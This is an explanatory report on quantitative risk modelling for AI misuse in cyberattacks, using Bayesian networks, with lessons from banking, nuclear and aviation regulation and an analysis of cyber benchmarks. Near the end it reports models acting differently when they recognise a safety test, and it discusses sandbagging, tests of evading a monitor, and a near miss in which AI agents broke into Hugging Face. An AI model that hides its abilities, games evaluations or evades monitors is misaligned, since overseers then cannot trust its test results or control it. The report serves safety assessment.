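Jackson and colleagues at Berkeley started from a threshold and asked what evidence would show that it had been crossed. Their sample threshold is crossed if AI changes attackers' methods so much that defenders can't keep up, or so quickly or dramatically that the threat landscape shifts. They would judge whether defenders are keeping up by how easily attacks can be mitigated and victims can recover. They admit that this wording has some of the faults they criticise in companies' frameworks. "Dramatic", for example, is no easier to measure than "significant".

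They then narrowed the threshold to phishing and divided the effect of AI into four parts, each with possible evidence about attack and defence.

| Effect of AI | Evidence about attackers | Evidence about defenders |
|---|---|---|
| More realistic messages and websites | Benchmarks; attempts to get past refusals and content filters | Tests of email filters and of tools that detect AI-generated content |
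| Better targeting | Benchmarks; intelligence on attackers' current methods | Loss of accuracy when filters face personalised messages; studies of staff training |
| Automated campaigns | Tests of planning and tool use; prices of criminal AI services | Time needed to contain an attack; how often companies retrain their detection models |
| More attacks | Past attack counts; criminals' access to powerful models; studies of how much AI helps people at different skill levels | Refusal rates; cost of defences and the chance that companies use them properly |

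Each row would become one or more variables with a few possible states. For instance, the increase in the volume of AI-enabled phishing has four states in the sketch. Arrows would link it to other variables, such as how widely AI tools with offensive abilities are available and how well filters detect phishing. The sketch includes variables for defence, whereas SaferAI treats defence as fixed.

The sketch ends with whether an employee opens a malicious email. The variables leading to this include the AI's mastery of language and the company's email filter. Jackson and colleagues present the sketch as an illustration and have not built a complete model for phishing. They tried some small "toy" networks and found that there was enough published information, but that extracting and combining it would take a lot of work. They also say there is no standard method for turning a test result into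 a probability.

Some of the evidence they collected shows why this is difficult. In a 2024 experiment by Heiding and colleagues, 54% of recipients clicked the link in phishing emails that AI had researched and written. The rate was about the same for emails by human experts, but only 12% for traditional phishing emails. The researchers also found that the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 97.25% of phishing emails without any false alarms.

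Suppose a modeller used these figures for a company that runs such a filter. The chance that an AI-written email gets through and the employee clicks would be

0.0275 × 0.54 = 1.5%

This is much lower than the 12% for a traditional email sent to a company with no filter. But if attackers learned to write emails that the filter caught only 80% of the time, the chance would rise to 10.8%. The result depends far more on the filter than on how persuasive the AI is, which a developer would miss if it tested only its model's writing.

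The modeller would also have to decide whether the figures apply outside the experiment, since the recipients may not have behaved like employees at work. The emails that the filter missed may have been the most persuasive ones, in which case multiplying the two figures would underestimate the risk.

Attack counts are even harder to use. An industry group recorded about 1.13 million phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2025, four times as many as in the same quarter of 2020. The variable in the sketch is the increase that AI caused, and nobody knows how many of these attacks would have happened without AI. Jackson and colleagues say that a baseline from before generative AI is needed, but just comparing the two quarters would attribute the whole increase to AI, including any part that had other causes.

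Some of the evidence also went out of date quickly, so a network built on it would soon have needed new numbers. In a 2022 model by Lohn and Jackson, AI matched human experts, at a 30% click rate, only under the most optimistic assumptions about AI progress. Two years later, the experiment by Heiding and colleagues found a click rate of 54%. In another study that the Berkeley researchers cite, GPT-3.5 produced working phishing websites only 31% of the time, partly because it could process just 16,000 tokens at once, whereas GPT-5 can process 400,000.

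Even with good numbers, the sketch could not yet be used to check whether its threshold had been crossed, because an opened email is only an early step in an attack. The network would need variables for what the attacker does next, how quickly the company recovers and how much damage follows, and someone would have to define when the shift becomes "dramatic". SaferAI's networks already include later attack steps and financial losses, so the two designs could be joined, with an email filter from the sketch replacing the fixed chance of success in SaferAI's phishing networks.

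### Beyond cyberattacks

SaferAI said in 2026 that it was applying its method to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and that it planned to publish all nine cyber networks with their estimates. It also said it had begun working with AI safety institutes and the European Commission to help organisations develop their own risk models. A regulator would be taking a considerable further step if it used such a model to decide whether a developer is within its risk tolerance.

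Murray and colleagues intend the method to cover the four kinds of systemic risk in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI: cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. They don't claim that it works for harms that spread slowly through society, such as disruption of the labour market.

One of the method's main assumptions is that modellers can first estimate the risk without AI and then adjust it. This will be harder for biological weapons, because there have been hardly any biological attacks to learn from, compared with thousands of ransomware attacks. Murray and colleagues point out that the lack of recent attacks at least sets an upper limit on the risk, but this limit is not very informative. Twenty years without a certain kind of attack would, on its own, rule out only a yearly chance above about 14%, at 95% confidence. A developer with a tolerance of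 1% a year would have to get most of its baseline from expert judgment.

The method is also hard to apply to attacks that have never happened. SaferAI gives the example of unskilled hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium processing plant. If nobody does this today without AI, the starting number of attackers is zero, and multiplying zero by any increase still gives zero. Experts would have to estimate the number of attackers with AI from scratch. SaferAI says kinds of attack that nobody has imagined yet would need an entirely different approach.

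## What banks, security teams and nuclear regulators do

Jackson and colleagues recommend Bayesian networks for AI partly because they have been "successfully applied in other risk management domains". But what counts as success depends on what the network is for. A bank can use one to find out which controls to improve even if the predicted losses are wrong, but showing that a company is within its risk tolerance requires a roughly accurate prediction.

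### Traffic lights in a bank

Banks monitor many everyday risks without a Bayesian network. The board approves a *risk appetite statement*, which sets out how much of each kind of risk the bank will accept. Managers then choose key risk indicators and divide the range of each into green, amber and red bands. Every indicator has an owner, who must alert more senior people when the indicator moves into a worse band.

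A hypothetical bank's board accepts losses of up to $5 million a year from payments sent to the wrong account. Each error costs $10,000 on average, so the limit is 500 errors a year, or just under 42 a month. The head of payments is responsible for the indicator, which is the number of these errors each month.

| Errors per month | Band | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 0–30 | Green | The head of payments includes the figure in a monthly report |
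| 31–40 | Amber | The head of payments explains the cause to the risk department within a week |
| More than 40 | Red | The chief risk officer hears the same day and can suspend some kinds of payment |

One month, the count rises from 25 to 36. The head of payments finds that a software update has switched off a check on account numbers, and turns it back on. The 11 extra errors have cost about $110,000, and the bank is still well within its limit.

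The scheme costs little to run, and everyone knows who has to act. Its weak point is the figure of $10,000 per error. Ten errors of $1 million each would cost the bank twice its yearly limit while the indicator stayed green. The indicator can also turn red by chance. If the true average were 30 errors a month, the bank would have about a one-in-three chance of at least one red month in a year.

AI developers could adopt the bands, the owners and the escalation rules right away, but they would find it much harder to set a figure like the $10,000. A bank can calculate that figure from thousands of past errors, whereas nobody has comparable records of the damage that follows when a model's score on a hacking test rises by ten points.

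### Networks for operational losses

Banks also suffer rare, large losses that they can't predict from a monthly count. *Operational risk* is the risk of losses from fraud, mistakes, failed systems and outside events, not from bad loans or falling markets. Under the Basel II accord of 2004, banks could use their own models to decide how much capital (shareholders' money that can absorb losses) to hold against this risk. The capital had to be enough to cover a year's operational losses in 999 years out of 1,000.

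*Using Bayesian Networks to Model Expected and Unexpected Operational Losses* (Neil, Fenton and Tailor, 2005) argued that past losses alone could not support such an estimate. Banks had few large losses on record, staff did not report everything, and old losses became less informative as controls changed. The paper proposed combining loss records with what experienced staff knew about the controls.

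In one example, the effectiveness of a bank's controls has arrows to the number of losses in a year and the size of a loss. Both of these have arrows to the total loss for the year. Effectiveness has seven levels, from best to worst.

| Level of controls | Probability | Average losses per year | Average size of a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 5% | 0.5 | $5,000 |
| 2 | 11% | 2 | $10,000 |
| 3 | 22% | 5 | $20,000 |
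| 4 | 43% | 10 | $50,000 |
| 5 | 11% | 15 | $60,000 |
| 6 | 5% | 25 | $70,000 |
| 7 (worst) | 3% | 40 | $80,000 |

Neil and colleagues compared this network with a simpler one that had almost the same average number and size of losses but treated number and size as independent. The total loss that the bank would exceed in one year out of 100 was $1.9 million in the simpler network and $4.9 million in the one with the controls. The second figure is higher because poor controls make losses both more frequent and larger. The worst level of controls has a probability of 3% but accounts for almost a fifth of the expected loss.

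Both totals match a calculation that gives all of a year's losses the same size. If each loss varied separately, the totals would be about $0.9 million and $3.5 million, so the common cause would matter even more. The same effect could arise in AI if a developer's weak security made incidents both more frequent and more serious.

Neil and colleagues suggested that managers score their controls every month or quarter and use the network to turn the scores into a predicted loss. They pointed out that the frauds at Barings and Allied Irish Bank had built up over long periods, during which managers could have stopped them. Advocates of Bayesian networks want AI developers to use them in much the same way.

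A large South African bank was already using the approach, and early results suggested that it worked on a large scale and suited the bank's business units. But Neil and colleagues thought it "premature to claim validity" or to say whether a regulator would accept it.

Later work did little to settle whether these networks predict losses well. Cowell, Verrall and Yoon (2007), in *Modeling Operational Risk With Bayesian Networks*, built a network for a fictional online business. They showed how to combine risk factors into a distribution of losses, update the probabilities with data, and track how well the predictions match what happens. A bank would need all of this, but predictions about a fictional business can't be tested against real losses. *Operational risk modelling and organizational learning in structured finance operations* describes a network that relies on experts' probabilities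 because loss data were scarce. It includes a sensitivity analysis but illustrates the forecasts with a hypothetical case.

ORX's *Exploring risk exposure methodologies* (2021) described scenarios based on Bayesian networks as increasingly popular among financial institutions but not yet widespread. ORX, an industry association for operational risk, was testing whether its members could share basic structures and adapt them to their own circumstances. Its first two scenarios were a pandemic and a supplier failure.

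Banks have shown that they can build these networks and that some managers find them useful. There is much less evidence that the networks predict large losses accurately.

### The end of banks' own models for capital

The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, eventually decided against letting banks use their own operational-risk models to set their capital. Its *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016) explained that the models were complex and differed so much between banks that supervisors couldn't compare the results. This had made capital requirements more variable and reduced confidence in them.

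The example by Neil and colleagues shows how such differences arise. Two banks could have the same controls and history of losses, but one might treat the number and size of losses as independent while the other links them. The second bank's estimate of its losses in a bad year would then be two and a half times as high, and a supervisor who saw only the results would think that bank was much riskier.

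According to the Bank for International Settlements' summary *Operational risk standardised approach* (2019), the Basel Committee replaced all the Basel II methods for operational risk with a new formula in December 2017. It starts from a measure of the bank's income. For a bank with €2 billion on this measure, the basic capital requirement is 12% of the first billion and 15% of the second, or €270 million. The formula then adjusts for the bank's average losses over ten years. If those losses doubled from €18 million to €36 million a year, the requirement would rise from €270 million to about €335 million. The formula does not take the bank's controls into account, but two supervisors with the same accounts will get the same answer.

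The committee's revised text took effect in January 2023 (BIS). The Federal Reserve's *Fact Sheet on Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026) sets out a plan to remove the advanced approaches in the United States too. These approaches apply to banks with at least $700 billion in assets, and the law firm Orrick (2026) confirms that the proposal would end those banks' reliance on internal models.

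Banks could keep their models, and *Op risk modelling to survive move to SMA* reported that they would use them for "Pillar 2", the part of the rules under which banks and supervisors consider risks that the standard formula misses.

The committee's decision is a warning about using a company's own network to decide whether the company complies. Neil and colleagues listed a lower capital requirement among the likely benefits of their approach. An AI developer would have a similar incentive to favour assumptions that kept its estimated risk below the tolerance, especially if a higher result would delay a release. The decision covered every kind of internal model, so it isn't evidence that Bayesian networks are less accurate than the alternatives.

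Bank supervisors also had advantages that an AI regulator would lack. They could examine the models of many banks, and the banks could compare their estimates with years of losses, whereas AI developers have no such record of large losses. Jackson and colleagues note in their workshop paper that the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 call for assessments of systemic risk but largely don't specify the methods.

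### Cyber risk and FAIR-BN

*Modelling cyber risk* describes Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) as the method banks most often use to quantify cyber threats. FAIR divides risk into the frequency of losses and their size, then divides each further.

Suppose attackers come across a company's payroll system 50 times a year and decide to attack it 40% of the time. That makes 20 attacks. If the attackers' abilities exceed the strength of the defences in 10% of cases, the company suffers two successful attacks a year. Each one costs $100,000 directly, and one in four leads to another $400,000 in fines and lost customers. The expected loss is

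2 × ($100,000 + 0.25 × $400,000) = $400,000 a year

The standard FAIR tool has a fixed structure and accepts only *triangular distributions*, each set by a lowest, most likely and highest value. *A Bayesian Network Approach for Cybersecurity Risk Assessment* (Wang, Neil and Fenton, 2020) rebuilds the tool as a Bayesian network called FAIR-BN, which has neither restriction. The paper compares both versions with a Monte Carlo simulation of a million draws from the same model.

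The simulation, FAIR-BN and the standard tool gave similar results in ordinary cases. The standard tool did worse when there was a small chance of an extremely high number of losses. In one such test, the 99th percentile of the total loss was 42,892 in the simulation, 43,254 with FAIR-BN and 29,705 with the standard tool, which is about 31% below the simulation's figure.

This shows that FAIR-BN does the arithmetic correctly. Wang and colleagues chose the inputs themselves and compared the outputs with a simulation instead of with companies' losses, so the result doesn't show that the model describes real attacks. Plain simulation was just as suitable for the arithmetic, and they recommend the network mainly to analysts who want to add to the model. Neil and Fenton have ties to Agena, whose software they used to build the network.

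One of their additions deals with the reactions that SaferAI's critic worried about. A company decides whether to buy a defence that costs 100 units, and a successful attack would cost it 200. The attacker sees what the company has done before deciding how to attack. The published results imply that the defence lowers the chance of a successful attack from 72% to 14%, so the expected costs are

100 + 0.14 × 200 = 128 with the defence

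0.72 × 200 = 144 without it

The company should buy the defence. The diagram needs no loop because the company moves first and the attacker responds once. But somebody has to estimate how the attacker will respond, and the probabilities in this example are invented.

Security teams are more like AI developers than the head of payments is, because their opponents adapt. Rohan Amin, JP Morgan's chief information security officer, called estimates of the loss from a particular cyber event "at best, a guess". His bank at least knows which systems it owns and can watch them for attacks, whereas an AI developer has to consider victims all over the world, most of whom will never tell it what happened. In their workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues write that methods like FAIR assume human attackers with fairly stable abilities, which is a poor description of attackers who get a better AI model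 every few months.

### Reactor accidents before and after Three Mile Island

Nuclear engineers have calculated the probability of catastrophes since the 1970s, mostly with fault trees and *event trees*. An event tree starts from a fault, such as a broken pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system works. Engineers use fault trees to calculate the probability of each branch. If a certain kind of pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and the emergency cooling then fails one time in 100, the core overheats in this way once in 100,000 years.

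The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the first large study of this kind, WASH-1400, in 1975. Regulators had earlier argued that physical barriers would contain even the worst accident. In 1966, experts realised that a molten core in a large reactor could break through those barriers, so regulators had to show that such an accident was unlikely enough. One adviser wondered whether they should "dare undertake such a study till we really know how".

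WASH-1400 estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. In 1978, outside reviewers concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, and they couldn't tell whether the estimate was too high or too low. The NRC stopped treating the overall figure as reliable in January 1979.

Two months later, part of the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve had stuck open, and the operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling. WASH-1400 had not predicted this accident, but it had found that small leaks and human errors contributed more to the risk than the large pipe breaks that regulators had focused on. The study was therefore more useful for identifying what could go wrong than for measuring the total risk.

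After the accident, the NRC made much more use of such calculations. In 1986, it adopted the goal that living near a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to a person's risk of dying in an accident. Americans then had about a 1 in 2,000 chance of accidental death each year, so the limit was about 1 in 2 million a year. The NRC also uses a benchmark of less than one case of core damage per reactor in 10,000 years. It treats these figures as goals for its regulations as a whole and still requires plants to have backup systems and safety margins, whatever the calculated risk.

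The benchmark applies to one reactor. If all of the roughly 90 reactors in the United States were at the benchmark, the chance of core damage somewhere in the country would be about 0.9% a year. The risks AI developers tolerate would add up too. If twelve developers each had a 1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 11% a year.

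Nuclear engineers also had better data than AI developers do. Paté-Cornell (2025) recalls in *Quantitative Risk Analysis* that the designers of the first plants borrowed data from the reactors in US Navy submarines. Many plants use similar pumps and valves, so a failure at one improves the estimates for the others. SaferAI similarly borrows data on crime committed without AI, but that data can go out of date as criminals change their methods. Paté-Cornell's approach starts with as complete a set of failure scenarios as possible. Jackson and colleagues doubt that anyone could specify such a set for AI, because general-purpose models work in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that hide their errors.

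### Colours and near-accidents

Since 2000, the NRC has used performance indicators, each rated in one of four colours, to judge how a plant is doing without waiting for a full recalculation. One indicator is the rate of unplanned *scrams*, or emergency shutdowns of the reactor, per 7,000 hours of operation over the previous four quarters.

| Unplanned scrams per 7,000 hours | Colour |
|---|---|
| Up to 3 | Green |
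| More than 3, up to 6 | White |
| More than 6, up to 25 | Yellow |
| More than 25 | Red |

A plant that ran for 7,500 hours and had four scrams would have a rate of 4 × 7,000 / 7,500, or 3.7, which is white. The NRC would carry out an extra inspection to find out why. It inspects plants with worse colours more intensively, and can order a plant to shut down if its performance becomes unacceptable.

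The NRC based the line between green and white on the normal range of performance across the industry, and used risk models to set the higher lines. At the line between white and yellow, a plant has roughly an extra 1 in 100,000 chance of core damage per year. At the line between yellow and red, the extra chance is roughly 1 in 10,000. Campos and colleagues want to derive indicator values for AI in much the same way. The NRC could set its lines this way because engineers already had risk models for individual plants and years of data on scrams.

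The colours depend partly on events that are common enough to count. For rarer events, the NRC has a programme that scores near-accidents. Analysts take an event that really happened, enter the failures into the plant's risk model, and calculate how likely core damage was at that point. For example, a plant loses its outside power, and one of its two emergency generators fails to start. If the other generator had a 1 in 100 chance of failing, and the operators a 1 in 50 chance of not restoring power in time, the probability of core damage was

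1/100 × 1/50 = 1 in 5,000

The NRC calls an event a *precursor* if this probability is at least 1 in a million, and a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000. The generator failure would be a precursor but not a significant one.

Such scores might have helped before Three Mile Island. In 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and the operators cut back the emergency cooling, as later happened at Three Mile Island. The Davis-Besse reactor was running at low power, and its operators noticed the open valve in time. The operators at Three Mile Island did not learn from the incident. Paté-Cornell gives the later example of BP's 2010 oil well accident in the Gulf of Mexico, before which the crew had ignored several near misses.

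AI developers have near misses too, such as the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Developers could record what happened and which safeguards failed or held. To score the event as the NRC does, they would also need a credible probability that the remaining safeguards would have failed, and enough similar events to check that probability. The NRC can compare events across the industry because plants have to report them. It also keeps its own inspectors at every operating plant, whereas METR's stay at Anthropic was voluntary.

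### Failure limits for aircraft

Aviation has the strictest numerical limits of these industries. Its limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours applies separately to each way an aircraft's systems could cause a catastrophe. The limits are looser for less serious failures.

| Effect of the failure | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Major: noticeably more work for the crew, or discomfort for passengers | 1 in 100,000 |
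| Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

Regulators derived the last figure from past accidents. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the risk equally among them, which gave one per billion flight hours for each. AI developers could divide a tolerance among several dangers in the same way, but they have neither the accident record nor a complete list of possible failures.

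Engineers calculate the probability of a catastrophic failure from the failure rates of an aircraft's parts, because no manufacturer can test an aircraft for a billion hours. Regulators also require that no single failure, however unlikely, can cause a catastrophe. The calculation can still go wrong if it relies on a mistaken assumption about people. Boeing's assessment of a flight-control system on the 737 MAX assumed that pilots would respond correctly within seconds if it activated by mistake. In two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, pilots could not regain control, and 346 people died.

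Aviation regulators require manufacturers to follow stricter development and testing procedures for software whose failure would have worse effects. They don't ask for the probability that the software contains a dangerous error, because software doesn't wear out as a pump does, and no accepted method can show that its failure rate is as low as one in a billion hours. AI models are software too, and engineers understand their inner workings far less well than those of a flight-control program.

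## Which indicators say something about the risk

AI developers lack failure records like those for reactors and aircraft, so they rely mostly on test scores. It is often unclear how much a score should change their estimate of the risk.

An indicator is informative if it appears much more often when the risk is high than when it is low. Statisticians call the ratio between the two frequencies the *likelihood ratio*. In the two-variable example, a positive result had a likelihood ratio of 0.85 / 0.15, or about 5.7. Multiplying the odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it. A prior of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, so the new odds are

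1/9 × 5.67 = 0.63

or 0.63 to 1, which is the 39% from the earlier calculation.

An indicator with a likelihood ratio of 1 doesn't change the probability that a model has a dangerous ability, even if the score is high. A pass on a very easy test has a ratio close to 1. If 98% of models with the ability pass, but so do 90% of models without it, a pass raises the probability only from 10% to 10.8%. A failure lowers it to about 2%. An easy test can therefore help rule out the ability, but a developer needs a hard test to detect it.

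### Seven kinds of evidence

| Indicator | Relevance to the risk | Cost | Delay | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Narrow skills in an artificial setting | Low | Days, before release | Training on the questions |
| Uplift study | What people achieve with and without AI | High | Weeks or months | Unsuitable participants or a generous baseline |
| Red-teaming | What experts can get the model to do | High | Weeks | Limits on the experts' time or access |
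| Safeguard test | How often the protections hold | Moderate | Days or weeks | Tuning the safeguards to known tricks |
| Usage logs | What real users attempt | Moderate | After release | Attackers who disguise their requests |
| Incident reports | Harm that has happened | Low | Months | Silence from victims |
| Outside threat data | Attackers' methods, whichever model they use | Varies | Weeks or months | Exaggeration by companies that sell protection |

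Murray and colleagues consider red-teaming and uplift studies the most comprehensive indicators, but their results apply to a single model and soon go out of date. Some uplift studies are also impossible, since nobody can recruit an elite state unit and measure its espionage with and without AI. Reports of incidents involving AI are still too scarce for statistical analysis and describe older models. Benchmarks also allow experts to estimate the effect of a model that solves harder tasks than any existing one.

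Jackson and colleagues warn that evaluations usually test narrow skills and give only a lower bound on what a model can do. They prefer open-ended challenges and simulated networks to security quizzes, because a model can know a lot about malware without being able to run an attack.

Developers sometimes assume a test is relevant without checking. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) calls a set of capture-the-flag challenges (hacking puzzles with a hidden text to find) a "meaningful proxy" for uplift because they are difficult and the model works through them alone. But uplift depends on what an attacker achieves with the model's help. A novice might get a lot of help from a model that can't finish the puzzles alone, and an expert might get little from one that can.

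The developer also has to enter each result under the right variable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers two versions of the same model, Mythos 5 for vetted partners and Fable 5 for the public. Fable 5 has classifiers that block hacking requests, and they flagged 407 of 410 attempts when Anthropic ran it on ExploitBench. A low score for Fable 5 would mainly be evidence about the safeguards, so Anthropic measured hacking ability on Mythos 5 with the safeguards off.

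The 407 flags are weaker evidence of safety than they look. They came from ordinary benchmark runs, in which nobody tried to disguise the request. The classifiers also took 27 turns on average to react, and the model could have made progress in that time.

### How SaferAI chose two benchmarks

SaferAI screened 24 cyber benchmarks for *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. It wanted tests that the best models had not yet mastered, that other researchers trusted, and that resembled the steps of a real attack. It also wanted a fixed scoring method, because updating an AI grader can change its scores. The tasks also had to be rankable by difficulty.

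Most of the 24 benchmarks consisted of multiple-choice questions or relied on an AI grader. SaferAI kept Cybench and BountyBench. It used Cybench mainly for attack steps that involve cryptography or creative use of tools, and BountyBench for steps that involve breaking into working software. Neither tests social engineering, such as writing phishing emails, so SaferAI's estimate for amateur phishing depends on scores from a different kind of task.

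Cybench measures each task's difficulty by the time the fastest human team needed for it. BountyBench has no such measure, so SaferAI had a language model rank the tasks in four ways, combined the rankings, and asked a cybersecurity expert to check some of them.

The rankings assume that a model that solves a hard task can also solve the easier ones. OpenAI's Codex agent, running the o3 model, showed how wrong this can be. It found the flaws in five BountyBench tasks, which SaferAI had ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st out of 47 in difficulty. SaferAI added up these ranks to get 113. It then looked for the longest run of tasks, starting with the easiest, whose ranks add up to no more than that:

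1 + 2 + … + 14 = 105

The network therefore treated the agent as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks, although the agent had solved only two of them. SaferAI calls the procedure imperfect and notes that the agent had three attempts at each task, which makes it look more capable.

As the tasks got harder, the nine human experts raised their risk estimates more steeply for BountyBench than for Cybench. SaferAI could not determine why. BountyBench may be more relevant to the attack steps it informs, or the five tasks the experts saw may have covered a wider range of difficulty. Giving experts equally difficult tasks from both benchmarks for the same attack step would help distinguish between these explanations.

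Some experts objected that the tasks did not match the steps. They thought that solving a BountyBench task involving a flaw in Gunicorn, a web server, might be better evidence of an ability to break into a company's website than solving a harder but less similar task. Many also found it hard to infer from hacking puzzles whether AI would help persuade a victim to pay a ransom. They argued that coding and negotiation skills used to improve together, but that newer training methods can produce a model that is excellent at coding and no better at negotiation. A coding score would then have a likelihood ratio close to 1 for the negotiation step.

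The simulated experts sometimes gave a lower estimate for a harder task than for an easier one. This contradicts their instructions, which said that the model could solve both. SaferAI suspects that they may have been influenced by how well each task fitted the step.

### Whether the scores still separate models

Cybench no longer separates the best models. The top score has risen from about 55% at the time of SaferAI's simulations to 100%, which both Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview reached. Anthropic did not run Cybench on Mythos 5 because it considers the benchmark largely saturated.

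Weaker models are still far from solving all of Cybench. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives results for four openly available models, which solved between 7 and 11 of the 40 tasks even with ten attempts at each. Much like the easy test above, Cybench can therefore still help show that a model is far behind the leaders.

The published BountyBench scores are too old to show how current models perform. In *BountyBench* (2025), the best agents found 12.5% of the flaws, exploited 67.5% and repaired 90%, with up to three attempts. SaferAI used only the figure for finding flaws, the hardest and most relevant task. The public leaderboard still listed agents built on 2025 models such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet when *Scalable Delphi* (2026) consulted it that December. Stanford AIMS Lab's database entry, *BountyBench*, covers ten agents and has results for only 28% of the agent-task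 combinations. Anyone who wants to update SaferAI's networks for a current model would probably have to run BountyBench themselves, which SaferAI says it may do in future.

Other benchmarks differ greatly in how well they separate strong models. Anthropic ran three of them on the same three models:

| Test | Claude Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: reproduces a known flaw from a description | 78.1% | 83.1% | 83.8% |
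| OSS-Fuzz: finds a flaw unaided and crashes the program | 61.5% | 76.7% | 80.0% |
| OSS-Fuzz: also gains the ability to write to the program's memory | 18.2% | 31.1% | 32.4% |
| ExploitBench: share of the stages of an attack completed | 40% | 69% | 78% |

Opus 4.8 looks almost as capable as Mythos 5 on CyberGym but completes about half as much on ExploitBench. A developer that used only CyberGym could miss most of the difference between a model it releases freely and one it restricts to vetted partners.

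*ExploitBench* (2026) divides an attack into 16 stages, from reaching the faulty code to taking full control, so a model gets credit for partial progress. But the benchmark was not useful for long, because OpenAI's Astra scored 100% within four months of the benchmark's publication. ExploitGym was not yet saturated in August 2026, when the best result in *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) was 25% with a two-hour limit and 35% with a six-hour limit.

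A developer that has to check its risk every few months can't rely on one benchmark. It needs to introduce a harder one before models score close to the maximum on the old one, and run both on the same models for a while so that it can compare the scores.

### When two tests share a flaw

In the earlier example, a second, independent positive test raised the probability of the ability from 39% to 78%. The yearly risk then rises from 1.78% to

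0.781 × 3.8% + 0.219 × 0.5% = 3.08%

If the second test merely repeats the first, the probability stays at 39% and the risk at 1.78%.

Most pairs of tests fall somewhere in between. A network can represent this by adding a shared parent, a variable with an arrow to both test results. For example, the answers to both tests may have leaked into the model's training data. Suppose there is a 10% chance of this, and that a leak makes the model pass both tests whether or not it has the ability. The chance of a positive result on each test is then:

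| | Answers leaked | Answers not leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Ability present | 100% | 83.3% |
| Ability absent | 100% | 5.6% |

Taken alone, each test is as accurate as before. A model with the ability still tests positive 85% of the time overall, and one without it 15% of the time. The difference appears when both tests are positive, which happens with probability

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.833² = 72.5% if the ability is present

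0.1 + 0.9 × 0.056² = 10.3% if it is absent

Bayes' rule then gives the probability of the ability:

(0.1 × 0.725) / (0.1 × 0.725 + 0.9 × 0.103) = 44%

The second test raised the probability by only five percentage points, and the yearly risk is 1.95% instead of 3.08%. The two positive results also raised the probability of a leak from 10% to 61%.

The developer would now learn most from a test with new questions. If that test has the error rates in the right-hand column, a positive result raises the probability that the model has the ability to 92% and the yearly risk to 3.5%. A negative result lowers them to 12% and 0.9%, bringing the risk back within the developer's tolerance of 1%. OpenAI did this for Astra when it rebuilt ExploitBench from more recent flaws.

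Besides leaked answers, another possible shared cause is the *harness*, the software that lets a model run commands and use tools during a test. *ExploitBench* found that changing the harness affected some models' results more than others', so a poor harness could make one model look weak on every test that uses it.

It is hard to estimate how much two tests overlap. Mythos 5 scored highest on all three of Anthropic's benchmarks, followed by Mythos Preview and then Opus 4.8, but the same ranking would appear whether the benchmarks all measured the ability well or shared a flaw. To tell the difference, researchers would need to run the benchmarks on models whose ability they had established in some other way, such as expert trials, and check whether the benchmarks tend to be wrong about the same models.

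### Tests that overstate or understate an ability

A lenient check can overstate a model's ability. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) compares two ways of checking whether a model has repaired a security flaw. Claude Opus 4.7's repairs stopped a sample attack in 90.2% of cases, but only 60.7% passed the tests written by the software's developers. In *PatchBench* (2026), the best agent, which ran GPT-5.6 Sol, stopped the original attack in 97.2% of tasks but solved only 59.2% under stricter checks of security and of whether the program still worked properly. A network that used the lenient scores for AI-assisted defence would overestimate the defenders' ability and so underestimate the risk.

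The bigger danger in measuring attackers' abilities is a score that is too low. In May 2026, *ExploitBench* concluded that publicly available models could not reliably escape one of Chrome's main protections, even when given a known flaw. A month later, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had taken full control in more than half of the same test environments. An outside tester with access only to public models would have greatly underestimated what the most capable models could do.

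*Elicitation*, testers' effort to get a model's best performance, matters more in some tests than in others. On ExploitBench, prompting Mythos 5 to keep trying whenever it stopped early raised its average only from 10.4 to 10.8 stages. But in tests of evading a monitor, Mythos 5 at first did worse than the older Mythos Preview, and most of the gap disappeared after Anthropic optimised the prompts or trained the model on successful attempts.

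A model may also behave differently if it thinks it is being tested. In one scenario, Mythos 5 came across a prescription for ten times the normal dose of a blood thinner. In its reasoning, it called the situation a "classic agentic safety test" and considered what the correct behaviour for the test would be. Anthropic measured this awareness from patterns in the model's internal activity, by translating that activity into text, and by asking the model afterwards how likely it was that the situation had been a test. All three methods gave high rates, but they agreed only weakly on which conversations were affected.

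When Anthropic suppressed the internal activity associated with a model's awareness of being tested, several kinds of misbehaviour became modestly more common. The company still thinks it unlikely that this awareness significantly undermined its overall conclusions. The equivalent problem for tests of ability is *sandbagging*, in which a model conceals what it can do. Stelling and colleagues list sandbagging among the ways advanced AI could undermine risk management, though Anthropic found no case of it when monitoring the pilot use of Mythos 5.

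A network can include a test's reliability as a variable of its own, with an arrow to the result. Suppose a developer is testing a stronger model and puts the prior probability of the dangerous ability at 50%. A negative result on the original test lowers this to 15%, and the yearly risk is

0.15 × 3.8% + 0.85 × 0.5% = 0.995%

which is just within the tolerance. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that a model with the ability would conceal it. The test then detects the ability only 0.8 × 85%, or 68%, of the time. After a negative result, the probability of the ability is

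(0.5 × 0.32) / (0.5 × 0.32 + 0.5 × 0.85) = 27%

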